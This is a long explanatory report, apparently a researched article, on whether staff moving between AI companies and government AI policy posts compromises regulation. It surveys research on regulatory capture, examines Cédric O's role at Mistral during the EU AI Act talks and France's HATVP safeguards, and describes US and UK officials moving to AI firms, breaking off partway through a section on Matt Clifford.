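# Does movement of staff between AI companies and government AI policy roles compromise regulation?

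## How a change of job could change a rule

The revolving door is the movement of people between public posts and the industries those posts regulate or affect. Examples include a minister who leaves office and lobbies for a company, and an engineer who leaves a company to test its products for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* traces attempts to restrict it by law back to at least the late 1800s. The practice became contentious in AI policy once governments began to write rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Critics say that job moves make those rules more favourable to the companies. Defenders say that governments need these recruits to understand and test advanced AI.

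A conflict of interest is a private interest that could influence, or appear to influence, how someone performs a public duty. It exists even if the person never acts on it. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation consistently serves the regulated industry, or another narrow group, instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term only when industry influence has produced an outcome against the public interest. By that definition, a bad rule that no company sought is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good one. Cultural capture works through shared outlook, social ties and respect, without payment or the promise of a job. Documents can usually show whether a conflict of interest exists, but capture is harder to establish because it requires showing what the rule would have been without the influence.

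According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), regulatory capture is more likely when innovation is fast, an industry knows far more than its regulators, and resources are concentrated. All three are true of AI. A handful of companies train the most advanced models, employ most of the people who understand them, and pay far more than governments do. Universities have fewer independent experts than one might expect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports, based on earlier work by Abdalla and Abdalla, that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point been funded or employed by a big technology company.

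### Favouring a future employer

The best-known worry is that officials will be lenient with a company they regulate because they hope to work there later. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, but an official hoping for a job only needs to see how the industry has treated lenient regulators before.

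Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, treats an official's prospect of a job at a regulated company as a stock option. The option pays max(αV − K, 0), where V is the company's value, α is the share of that value in the future pay package, and K is the official's present pay. If the company is worth $10 billion, the package carries 0.01% of it, and the official earns $200,000, leaving is worth $800,000. If the company doubles in value, leaving is worth $1.8 million; if it collapses, the official can stay put and lose nothing. The official therefore gains from decisions that raise the company's value, and also from decisions that make that value more volatile. This is a theoretical model with illustrative numbers, and it does not show how many regulators behave this way.

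Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found signs of the incentive among officials still in government. US law bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after they leave. Officials count as senior if their base pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. In payroll records covering 22 million federal employees, salaries bunched just below the threshold at 33 agencies. The economists estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies respond to the incentive, giving up 7.4% of pay to keep their prospects open. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, provided a check because its staff were exempt until 2013. Bunching appeared there only after the exemption ended. Once the restriction applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold had fewer outside options, and they did more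 enforcement work.

If officials favour future employers, they should treat those firms more leniently than similar ones, especially when the firms are hiring. But lenient treatment alone doesn't prove favouritism, because the official may be lenient with everybody or the firm may file better applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) used data on 1,023,669 US patent applications to separate these explanations. Many patent examiners leave to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. The Patent Office assigns applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners cannot pick easy cases from a firm they like.

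Overall, 63 in 100 applications ended in a patent. Examiners who later went into private practice granted about 4.6 more per hundred to firms in general, and a further 11.9 to the firm that would hire them, for a rate of roughly 79. The 4.6 points don't indicate favouritism towards a future employer, because they applied to all firms. After Tabakovic and Wollmann adjusted for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's usual success rate, the future employer's advantage was about 8.5 points.

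A personal liking for one firm could still explain that remainder, so the economists looked at other firms in the same ZIP code, where the examiner might also have found work. Those firms got 5.0 points more. The gap for future employers also moved with the labour market, averaging 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 in strong years. Only examiners who later left the patent office favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to take a job. Patents that went to future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality.

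Kalmenovitz and colleagues object that this type of evidence is also consistent with lenient conduct attracting job offers, or with firms recruiting regulators who were already pro-business. The ZIP-code and hiring-year results weaken these explanations but don't rule them out. Applying the method to AI is a harder problem, because it needs thousands of similar decisions, each made by one identifiable official, whereas a statute passes once, after many people have changed it.

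### The schooling argument

Officials who want industry jobs may instead enforce the rules vigorously, because doing so builds and advertises their skills. Economists call this the "schooling" or "human capital" hypothesis.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes*, tested it on 336 SEC trial lawyers and 284 civil cases about accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. Roughly a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, The New York Times reported. As IR Magazine described the results, the SEC recovered a larger fraction of the losses when its lawyer later joined a firm that defends clients against the agency. Criminal proceedings were likelier in those cases, and so was the naming of the chief executive as a defendant. The economists also found some evidence of lawyers going easy to win favour. And their data begin in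 court: JD Supra's *Breaking Study Confirms What I Think*, which welcomed the result, noted that the study leaves out the extensive and less public work before litigation, the stage at which a lawyer could let a case drop without anyone noticing.

Newer work supports the schooling side as well. In *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) traced the careers of senior US regulators from college onwards. Those who had moved between the public and private sectors regulated more and enforced more strictly than colleagues who had not. Kalmenovitz also worked on the payroll study, so the differing results do not come from rival groups of researchers. The payroll study measures what happens when an outside job becomes harder to take, while the career study compares different people, so its result may arise because able regulators attract both tough assignments and job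 offers.

Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, think the debate mistakenly treats the revolving door as a single practice. That seems right, and it suggests asking what each post lets an official show future employers. Law firms that do defence work want lawyers who win, and SEC lawyers can show that they do because trials are public. An official who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model likewise shows a skill that AI companies pay for, whereas one who drafts an exemption mainly shows goodwill towards them.

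### Access and inside knowledge

After leaving office, a person can sell introductions to former colleagues, or knowledge of how the office works. If clients are paying for the introductions, a lobbyist's revenue should fall when the contact leaves. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tested this with lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, they lost the connection but kept their knowledge. Their revenue fell by 24%, immediately and lastingly, and by more where the senator had been powerful. The working paper, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), reports the same sharp drop after unexpected departures, so the fall cannot be explained entirely by lobbyists winding down alongside an ageing senator. An early estimate by the same economists, in *“Revolving Door” Lobbyists* (2010),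 put the loss at 20%, or $177,000 a year. Clients evidently value access, but revenue figures cannot show whether that access changed any law.

Studies of the firms that hire former officials provide evidence more closely related to policy. Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, collected data on the first job after office of every former Japanese civil servant who reported one from 2009 to 2019. Companies that hired senior officials from the elite economic ministries later received more government loans than matched companies that hired none. Incerti's interviewees said these recruits were valued for their connections, and often doubted their technical skill. In the United States, Egerod (2024), in *The Revolving Door and Regulatory Enforcement*, found that firms paid lower tax rates after hiring former members of Congress. Selection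 may bias these results too, since a firm may hire an ex-official because it already expects dealings with the state.

If a firm benefits from a recruit's inside knowledge, the benefit should begin when the recruit arrives, continue after the recruit's old colleagues leave, and fade as the rules change. In *Caught in the Revolving Door*, Katic and Kim (2024) studied US regulators of agricultural biotechnology who moved to industry, and found that the firms' advantage depended on timing. According to Charles-Cadogan's summary, the advantage was concentrated just before the move. That pattern fits favour from a departing official better than it fits expertise used after the move.

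### Present holdings and a shared outlook

An official may already have investments in the industry, as the technology investor David Sacks did when he became a White House adviser on AI. The official then gains or loses money as the companies' value changes. Comparing the official's assets with their decisions can reveal this conflict of interest. It is harder to tell whether the investments influenced the decisions, because people who invest in a technology usually believe in it and might have decided the same way without the shares.

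Officials can favour an industry because they have come to think like the people in it, which is known as cultural capture. An article in ProMarket offers a possible example at the SEC. None of the enforcement lawyers whom its author identified as working there in 2015 left for traditional plaintiffs' litigation, the work of suing companies for investors, and only five of those there in 2019 had come from it. Staff with so few ties to that work may see cases as defence lawyers do, even without a bribe or job offer. A sign of cultural capture is leniency towards a whole industry, including by officials who never take a job in it.

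Recruits from industry are the obvious people to bring in such an outlook. Colonnello and colleagues (2023), whom Charles-Cadogan cites, found that banks had lower regulatory capital and grew faster when former financial executives sat on the boards of European bank supervisors. However, Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports research by the accounting scholar Sara Toynbee finding that favouritism towards a former employer fades with time.

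### What a closed door would cost

The case for recruiting from AI companies is that testing advanced models takes specialized experience. To find out whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack, a tester has to draw out its full abilities, which takes practice in training and prompting such systems. A clumsy test can make a dangerous model look safe. Most people with that practice got it at the companies. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, have to compete for them.

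A government with no experts is also open to capture, because it must take the industry's word. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight over technical detail, where they have better numbers and more capacity to produce them.

A ban on later industry jobs would deter good people too. Patent examiners who later left favoured future employers but, judged by citations, did better work on the whole than their colleagues. The patents they granted drew 6–9% more citations, except when the applicant was a future or prospective employer. For this reason, Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend restrictions based on their findings.

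### Two maps of influence in AI policy

No comparable measurement exists for AI rules. Wei and colleagues took a first step in January and February 2024 with 17 interviews, mostly with US specialists from government, research and civil society. They showed each interviewee a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. The status of technical experts and executives came up in seven, as did the media.

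The revolving door was not among these leading channels. Some experts saw no major problem yet, while another expected as much movement between government and industry as in the defence sector once rules were in force. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, the former French digital minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral. Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured.

The study records informed opinion about which channels companies use, but it cannot show that any of those channels changed a rule. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded current employees of companies that develop general-purpose models. The interviews took place before such rules were in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

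Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, instead checked 100 news articles for 27 patterns of capture and found 249 instances. The articles were published around the time of the final EU AI Act talks and three international AI summits. The patterns include revolving-door moves and officials' shareholdings, but evasion of existing law and arguments that regulation stifles innovation were more common. The counts depend on what journalists chose to report, which seldom includes private favours.

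### What each safeguard blocks

A cooling-off period is a set time after leaving office during which a former official may not take certain jobs or lobby certain people. It is meant to let the official's contacts go stale, and it makes the official less valuable to employers in the meantime. The US one-year ban still allows a lot. A former SEC lawyer may not write to the agency for a client, but may coach a colleague who does, and may discuss SEC business with Congress. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* made the same point about Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement. Longer bans have modest effects in simulations by Kalmenovitz and colleagues. A second year would cut leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%, partly because staff can keep their pay just under the ban's threshold.

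Recusal means stepping aside from a decision. US law requires it during job negotiations, as Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains, and it can also keep officials away from matters that affect their investments. It does not cover an official's unspoken hope of a future job. It also works better for a single case than for a general AI rule, which affects every company at once, so an official who had to step aside would have little left to do.

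Divestment, the sale of the holdings, removes the financial stake but does not change friendships, convictions or career plans. Disclosure does not block anything by itself, but it lets other people notice a conflict and object. It also makes research possible. Incerti could study Japan because a 2008 reform requires officials to report their next job. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough.

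There is no equivalent rule for a shared outlook, and many of those experts thought targeted remedies were largely hopeless. The remaining proposals are slower, such as hiring from more varied backgrounds and paying for technical expertise outside the industry so that officials can consult people outside it.

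## Cédric O, Mistral and the EU AI Act

Cédric O worked on French digital policy for five years, then helped found an AI company and opposed rules that would apply to it. He advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 to March 2019, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior ministerial post, until May 2022. By his own account, he closed the negotiations in Brussels on two EU laws for online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

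By July 2022, Cédric O had founded Nopeunteo, of which he was the only shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*. He co-founded Mistral in April 2023, held his shares through Nopeunteo, a consulting firm, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. These details come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the official record of a hearing in the lower house of the French parliament at which O testified under oath.

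The size of his stake is unclear. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, wrote that the shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. It did not say whether he had sold any or they had just risen in value. Either way, he had a financial interest in Mistral's success while he argued about how to regulate it.

He also had a semi-official role as a member of the committee on generative AI that the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up. Its other members included Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Google, Meta and large French companies. With the chairman of Airbus and a technology investor, O launched an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty".

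### What Parliament proposed and what survived

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI. It would ban a few uses, put strict rules on "high-risk" ones in fields such as hiring and policing, and leave most others alone. The proposal did not settle how to treat general-purpose AI models, which negotiators came to call foundation models. That question became urgent when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

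Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that in March 2023 the European Parliament's lead negotiators wanted to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, but that Parliament adopted a milder position in June after heavy lobbying. Under a new Article 28b, developers of foundation models would have to describe to regulators the "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have to tell people when content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

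Parliament then had to reach a compromise with the Commission and the Council, which represents the national governments. In October the Council was reportedly considering an extra tier for "very capable" models, with regular checks by independent auditors. France, Germany and Italy then reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

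The two sides reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, most of Parliament's binding obligations for these models disappeared, including checks on fundamental rights, while some transparency rules remained. Heavier duties applied only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. The group wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model above that threshold. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable". Jonas Andrulis, who ran the German AI company Aleph Alpha, praised "significant improvements on the finish line".

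The three governments had weakened the rules but not removed them. The threshold survived, and it is the part O likes least. At the 2026 hearing he complained that it applies to powerful models whether they study clouds for the weather service or recommend cat videos. He would rather tie the rules to risky uses, or to the number of people a company reaches. Corporate Europe Observatory objects that regulating only uses would leave developers largely unregulated and put the burden on the businesses that build on their models.

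### The HATVP's reservations

For three years after leaving office, a former French minister needs clearance from the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) before taking paid work in a company. The HATVP, which also reviews the private jobs of senior officials, can allow the job, refuse it, or allow it with binding conditions, called reservations. O asked to start a consulting firm. The HATVP agreed in June 2022, with four reservations, in its published opinion, *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022).

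The first reservation barred O from working for, advising or investing in any private company if, as a minister in the previous three years, he had supervised it, signed or advised on its contracts with the state, or proposed or advised on decisions about its operations. The ban also covered companies with close ownership or contractual ties to such a firm. Taking a stake in breach of this rule can be a crime, punishable by three years in prison and a €200,000 fine.

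Corporate Europe Observatory claims that the HATVP forbade O to own shares in tech companies. The restriction was narrower, and it could not have covered Mistral, which was founded eleven months after he left office. By the same reasoning, any former minister could found a new company in the sector he used to oversee.

The second reservation barred O from providing services to the ministries he had worked with. The ban lasted until 20 May 2025 for the ministries in charge of the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, and until 6 July 2023 for public accounts, which was part of his earlier portfolio.

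The third restriction matters most for the AI Act. Until the same dates, O could not approach those ministries on behalf of his business or its clients for any purpose, including lobbying. The ban on contact with the economy and digital ministries therefore lasted throughout the final negotiations.

The fourth applied to individuals rather than institutions. It covered ministers who had served alongside O and were still in the government. It also covered his former advisers, and those of several other ministers, if they had overlapped with him and still held public posts. For each person, the ban lasted three years from the end of their working relationship with O.

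None of the four reservations mentions the EU institutions or the French president's office. O could lobby the Commission for Mistral without breaching the reservations, even though he had negotiated in Brussels as a minister. It is also not obvious that sitting on a committee at the government's invitation counts as approaching the government.

The opinion applied only to the consulting business O had described, and he had to refer any new professional activity to the HATVP for the next three years. But the HATVP only suggested that he consult it before taking digital companies as clients or buying stakes in them. Mistral could fall under either provision. Co-founding a company looks like a new activity, but O held his shares through the consulting firm that the HATVP had already cleared, so he could argue that Mistral was another digital investment.

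O did go back to the HATVP about other jobs. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) cleared him to join the board of Artefact, a digital consultancy. *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) cleared a board seat at Solocal, a digital services company, and *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) cleared a new education business. All three decisions came with reservations, and none mentions Mistral. He had asked about Artefact in October 2023, when the dispute over foundation models was at its height and he was Mistral's public-affairs adviser.

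According to Electron Libre, the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O. It is unclear what the outcome was, or whether the HATVP ever gave an opinion on Mistral itself.

### The accusation and O's reply

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, together with the big American companies, captured the negotiations. It draws on work by two other lobbying watchdogs, LobbyControl in Germany and the Observatoire des multinationales in France. Mistral had 22 employees. Yet little more than two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, to discuss generative AI. President Emmanuel Macron also hosted the company for dinner at the Élysée Palace. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including one with the chancellor, Olaf Scholz.

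The group's wider count, in *Byte by byte*, covers 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023: 84 with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. In March 2024 the group gave a lower industry share for the year, 78%. These figures show who had access, but not what anyone said or whether an official changed position afterwards.

In December 2023 Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist French senator, told the government that O and Mistral had influenced its position to weaken the Act, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023), which cites a Euractiv report. Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister, replied that the government had listened to everyone and acted in the general interest, and that the HATVP was responsible for preventing conflicts of interest among former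 ministers. That answer carries less weight because none of the four opinions dealt with Mistral.

On 13 May 2026, Cyrielle Chatelain, the member of parliament leading the questioning, suggested that O's position had shifted when he moved from the government to Mistral. O, who was under oath, replied that it had not changed at all and offered to send her quotations. He said that the talks had begun while he was a minister, but that the provisions he publicly objected to appeared only in September 2023.

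His 2022 remarks make the first claim hard to accept in full. While still in office, he told a technology conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." According to Corporate Europe Observatory, he was willing to accept that this would mean different AI rules in the United States and Europe. The open letter he later helped to launch warned that the Act would open a "critical productivity gap between the two sides of the Atlantic".

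O's positions can be partly reconciled, because he may have consistently favoured regulating uses of AI and opposed regulating models. The 2022 proposal mainly regulated uses, and he still supports rules of that kind. In 2026 he regretted a delay to the high-risk rules, including those for products aimed at children, although he now runs an education company that would have to follow them. But he does seem less willing than before to accept a gap between European and American rules.

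Cédric O's dates are partly right. Parliament had adopted its obligations for foundation models in June 2023, three months before the date he gives for the provisions he says he opposed. The tier for the most capable models became public only in October, which roughly fits his account and matches what he complained about in 2026. However, he had also criticized the foundation-model provisions more broadly, writing that they would in effect prohibit European large language models. When Chatelain asked him which articles caused the trouble, he could not remember.

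Even if Cédric O clearly changed his mind, that would not prove that his shares were the cause, because ChatGPT came out six months after he left office and changed many people's views on AI. He would have had a conflict of interest even if his views had stayed the same, because of his stake in Mistral and his public-affairs job.

### Would France have resisted anyway?

Germany offers the best comparison. Aleph Alpha got repeated access to the top of the government, and in August 2023 Andrulis met the whole cabinet at its retreat. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company asked for rules on AI applications and none on the models themselves. The German government adopted that position. Corporate Europe Observatory's account of this success includes no former minister, so a promising national AI company could apparently get a hearing without one.

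Something similar happened in Paris, where Macron's dinner guests included Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI company, Dust. Polu wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next. Polu was describing his own importance, so his account deserves some caution, but he had access to Macron as an entrepreneur.

France also had its own reasons to resist. The government wanted a domestic AI industry and hoped that Mistral, which had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding, would become a European rival to ChatGPT. Officials who already believed in that policy could see without O's help that strict rules might hurt the company. He had spent five years working on digital policy under the same president, so he and the officials may already have agreed. His ties to the government could still have mattered, for instance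 by making Mistral's warnings more credible than those of an unknown start-up.

Larger companies had been making the central argument before Mistral existed. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had said much the same shortly before it released ChatGPT. Meta later sent governments a 134-page document proposing wording for dozens of articles. In October, Microsoft asked negotiators to focus only on the most capable models. The final deal, which places heavier duties on models above a threshold, looks closer to that request than to O's wish to leave models unregulated.

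Corporate Europe Observatory replies that the European start-ups made the decisive difference. A French or German minister could defend a national company more easily than an American giant. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that, according to people involved in the talks, the big companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the work for them. Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The companies announced the deal in February 2024, with a €15 million investment by Microsoft.

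This is decent evidence that Mistral mattered, but much weaker evidence that O's time as a minister did. The group calls his role "outsized" without identifying any contact between him and a French official that preceded a change in the government's position. Finding out would require comparing dated notes of such contacts with successive drafts of the French negotiating position. The notes would also show whether he had respected the ban on approaching his old ministries. O's conflict of interest is well documented and his influence is plausible, but nobody has shown that France would have taken a different line without him.

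### Enforcing the reservations

The case came up again on 18 February 2026, when the National Assembly's law committee questioned Jean Maïa, the HATVP's president, about his reappointment. Without naming O, the member of parliament Philippe Latombe described a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a well-known French AI company and lobbied the EU institutions for it. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce its reservations. He said a newly adopted inspection plan should help. He declined to judge whether the law was too permissive and did not say what had become of any file.

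The HATVP relies heavily on reservations. It issued 641 opinions on job moves in 2025 (HATVP, 2026). It allowed 76.6% of the moves with reservations and 20.4% without, and refused 3%. These figures include moves into government as well as out of it, and a little over 60% were moves to the private sector. The HATVP therefore issued about 490 new sets of reservations that year, each of which can last up to three years.

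France's Court of Auditors found in May 2025 that the HATVP did not follow up on its reservations well enough and that some breaches went unpunished. Maïa (2026), in *Douze ans au service de l'intégrité publique*, accepts the criticism and blames gaps in the law. The HATVP can ask a former minister for explanations and documents, and refusing to provide them is a crime. If it learns of a breach, it publishes a special report and sends the case to a prosecutor. It published such a report on another former minister, Fleur Pellerin, in 2018. But the HATVP cannot require the new employer or the old ministry to hand over information, and it cannot impose a fine itself.

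The HATVP therefore depends a good deal on what former ministers choose to tell it. It cleared O to join the boards of Artefact and Solocal partly because he said he had taken no relevant decisions about either company. To check whether he had lobbied his old ministry for Mistral, it could question him and search public sources, but it could not compel Mistral or the ministry to hand over records. Maïa wants Parliament to give the HATVP that power. He also asked for six more staff for 2026 but did not get them.

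The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has also started to clarify the rules by ruling on two appeals against three HATVP decisions. Its *Prévention des conflits d’intérêts* explains that the court considered the HATVP's review of a minister's declaration of interests for the first time, and set out how the HATVP should review public employees' moves to private companies. O, as a minister, came under a separate law from public employees. The government has since drafted two bills on public integrity, and the Conseil d'État, in its role as the government's legal adviser, gave its view on them in *Avis sur un projet de loi organique portant diverses dispositions*.

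## Officials who leave for AI companies, and investors who hold AI posts

Cédric O got his stake in Mistral after leaving office. Other officials have gone to AI companies that their governments were already dealing with, and some investors have taken government AI posts while keeping part of their portfolios.

### How many officials leave

The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group in Washington, searched for senior officials of Joe Biden's administration who had gone into the AI industry. Its tracker, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), listed 98 of them when it went online on 3 August 2026 and more than 100 nine days later. OpenAI had hired 22, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

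The group argues that these recruits help companies win contracts and avoid regulation, and that a future Democratic administration should keep them out of senior AI posts. The recruits probably have little influence with the Trump White House. The concern is mostly about what they would do if they returned to government.

The count shows that AI companies hire many former officials, but not that they hire an unusual number. The researchers looked for former officials at AI companies, so they did not count those who went to universities, banks or law firms. Without those figures, nobody can work out what share of Biden's senior staff joined the industry, or compare it with the share that joined, say, drug companies. The group also defines the industry broadly enough to include chip makers, venture capital firms and consultancies with AI clients. The jobs vary a lot too. For example, one former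 State Department official on the list manages a child-safety project at Meta.

Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, made a better comparison by tracing where 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy went. Most of the top figures had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the industry. By contrast, David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic, in a post reported by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. The Revolving Door Project found that OpenAI had hired more Biden officials than Anthropic.

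Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in October 2026, studied 27 former chief AI officers of US agencies. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. GovCIO Media & Research's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* explains that chief AI officers coordinate their own agency's use of AI and manage its risks. They therefore have more say over what the government buys than over how it regulates developers.

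The finding is some evidence that people do not use the post to break into AI companies. It is less reassuring about people who came from the technology industry and went back to it, because their careers did not change direction either, and they had good reason to expect to return all along.

### American leavers

US law lets former officials take almost any job but restricts whom they can contact afterwards. They may never lobby the government for someone else about a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, on which they personally did substantial work. The ban lasts two years for matters they were responsible for during their last year in office but did not substantially work on themselves. Senior officials also face the one-year ban on contacting their former agency.

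An official who worked on an export-control case against one AI company could therefore never lobby for that company about the case. But an official who wrote a national AI strategy faces no lifetime ban on lobbying about it, because a strategy does not involve specific parties.

Dean Ball's move to OpenAI illustrates the gap. He was a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) credits him with drafting most of Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. He left in August 2025, and by August 2026 he was running a new OpenAI team that works on the company's AI policy and internal governance. Even if he had been paid enough to count as a senior official, the one-year ban would have been about to expire.

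In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, Ball called the job a chance to shape a new kind of institution. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted Ball to test its thinking and did not expect him always to agree. Ball had publicly criticised the industry and the government. There is no public evidence that he wrote any part of the plan to please OpenAI, and a plan meant to speed up American AI would also have suited most of OpenAI's competitors.

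Dan Driscoll resigned as secretary of the Army in September 2026, and two months later OpenAI announced that he would be its senior counselor for national security modernization. The one-year ban stops him from lobbying his old department for OpenAI, and a 2017 defence law also bars people who held the highest ranks from lobbying the Pentagon for up to two years. He can still advise OpenAI on how the Pentagon works.

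In office, Driscoll had pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems. Gwanhoo Lee, a business professor quoted in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), sees the appointment as part of OpenAI's effort to strengthen its relationship with the government. The company had put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. Driscoll said he was joining to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly.

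His software policy could benefit OpenAI, but also every other commercial supplier, and nobody has linked it to his later job. It would help to know when he and OpenAI started negotiating, because from then on he would have had to step aside from matters affecting the company. He left after reported clashes with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, which may have made his contacts at the top of the Pentagon less useful.

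Chris Liddell's case is the weakest of the three as an example of a favour repaid. He was deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, which ended in January 2021, and joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, years after the temporary bans had run out. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, so he could hardly have favoured it in office. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the company wanted his judgement and his experience of technology and governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026).

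In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take down its Fable and Mythos models for a time, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports. Anthropic spent about $5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year, including payments to outside firms. Its connections did not protect it from the order, though they may have helped it resolve the dispute sooner.

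### British leavers

Britain's Business Appointment Rules require former ministers and senior officials to seek advice before they take an outside job within two years of leaving office. Until October 2025 most prominent cases went to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which could recommend a waiting period and other conditions but, unlike France's HATVP, could not forbid a job.

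The usual conditions include a two-year ban on lobbying the government for the new employer. In a typical case published by the Cabinet Office (2025), the former official also may not use government contacts to influence policy. The two years run from the day the person leaves office, so someone who takes a job eighteen months later has only six months of the ban left.

Rishi Sunak left office as prime minister in July 2024 and remained a member of parliament. In October 2025 ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) covered his application to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, and another letter covered a similar post at Microsoft. *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the committee worried he could give the companies an "unfair advantage", particularly while Microsoft and others were trying to influence AI regulation. ACOBA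 attached conditions to both posts. Sunak said he would give the pay to the Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he founded with his wife.

By then Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had also applied to work for Anthropic, in external affairs. In a June 2025 letter on that job, ACOBA raised similar concerns about access and influence. Sunak's government had preferred voluntary commitments over an AI law, which suited the companies, but it had also set up the first AI safety institute, to test their models. There is no sign that Sunak chose either policy with a job in mind.

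ACOBA closed on 12 October 2025 (Civil Service Commission, *Petitgas, Franck*). The prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards took over the cases of former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those of the most senior civil servants. In February 2026 the Commission attached conditions when Michael Potter, a former government chief digital officer, applied to join UKAI, an AI trade body (Civil Service Commission, 2026). The new system still relies heavily on letters. When the Commission found that a former Downing Street official had broken the rules through her consultancy, its head, Gisela Stuart, wrote to the official to set out the breach (*Compliance with the Business Appointment Rules*, 2026).

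### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford played a much larger part in British AI policy than most officials who leave. He represented Sunak in the preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, helped build the task force that became Britain's AI safety institute, and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan that Keir Starmer's government published in January 2025. He stopped advising Starmer in July 2025 for what he called "purely personal reasons", The Stack reported, but stayed on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science.

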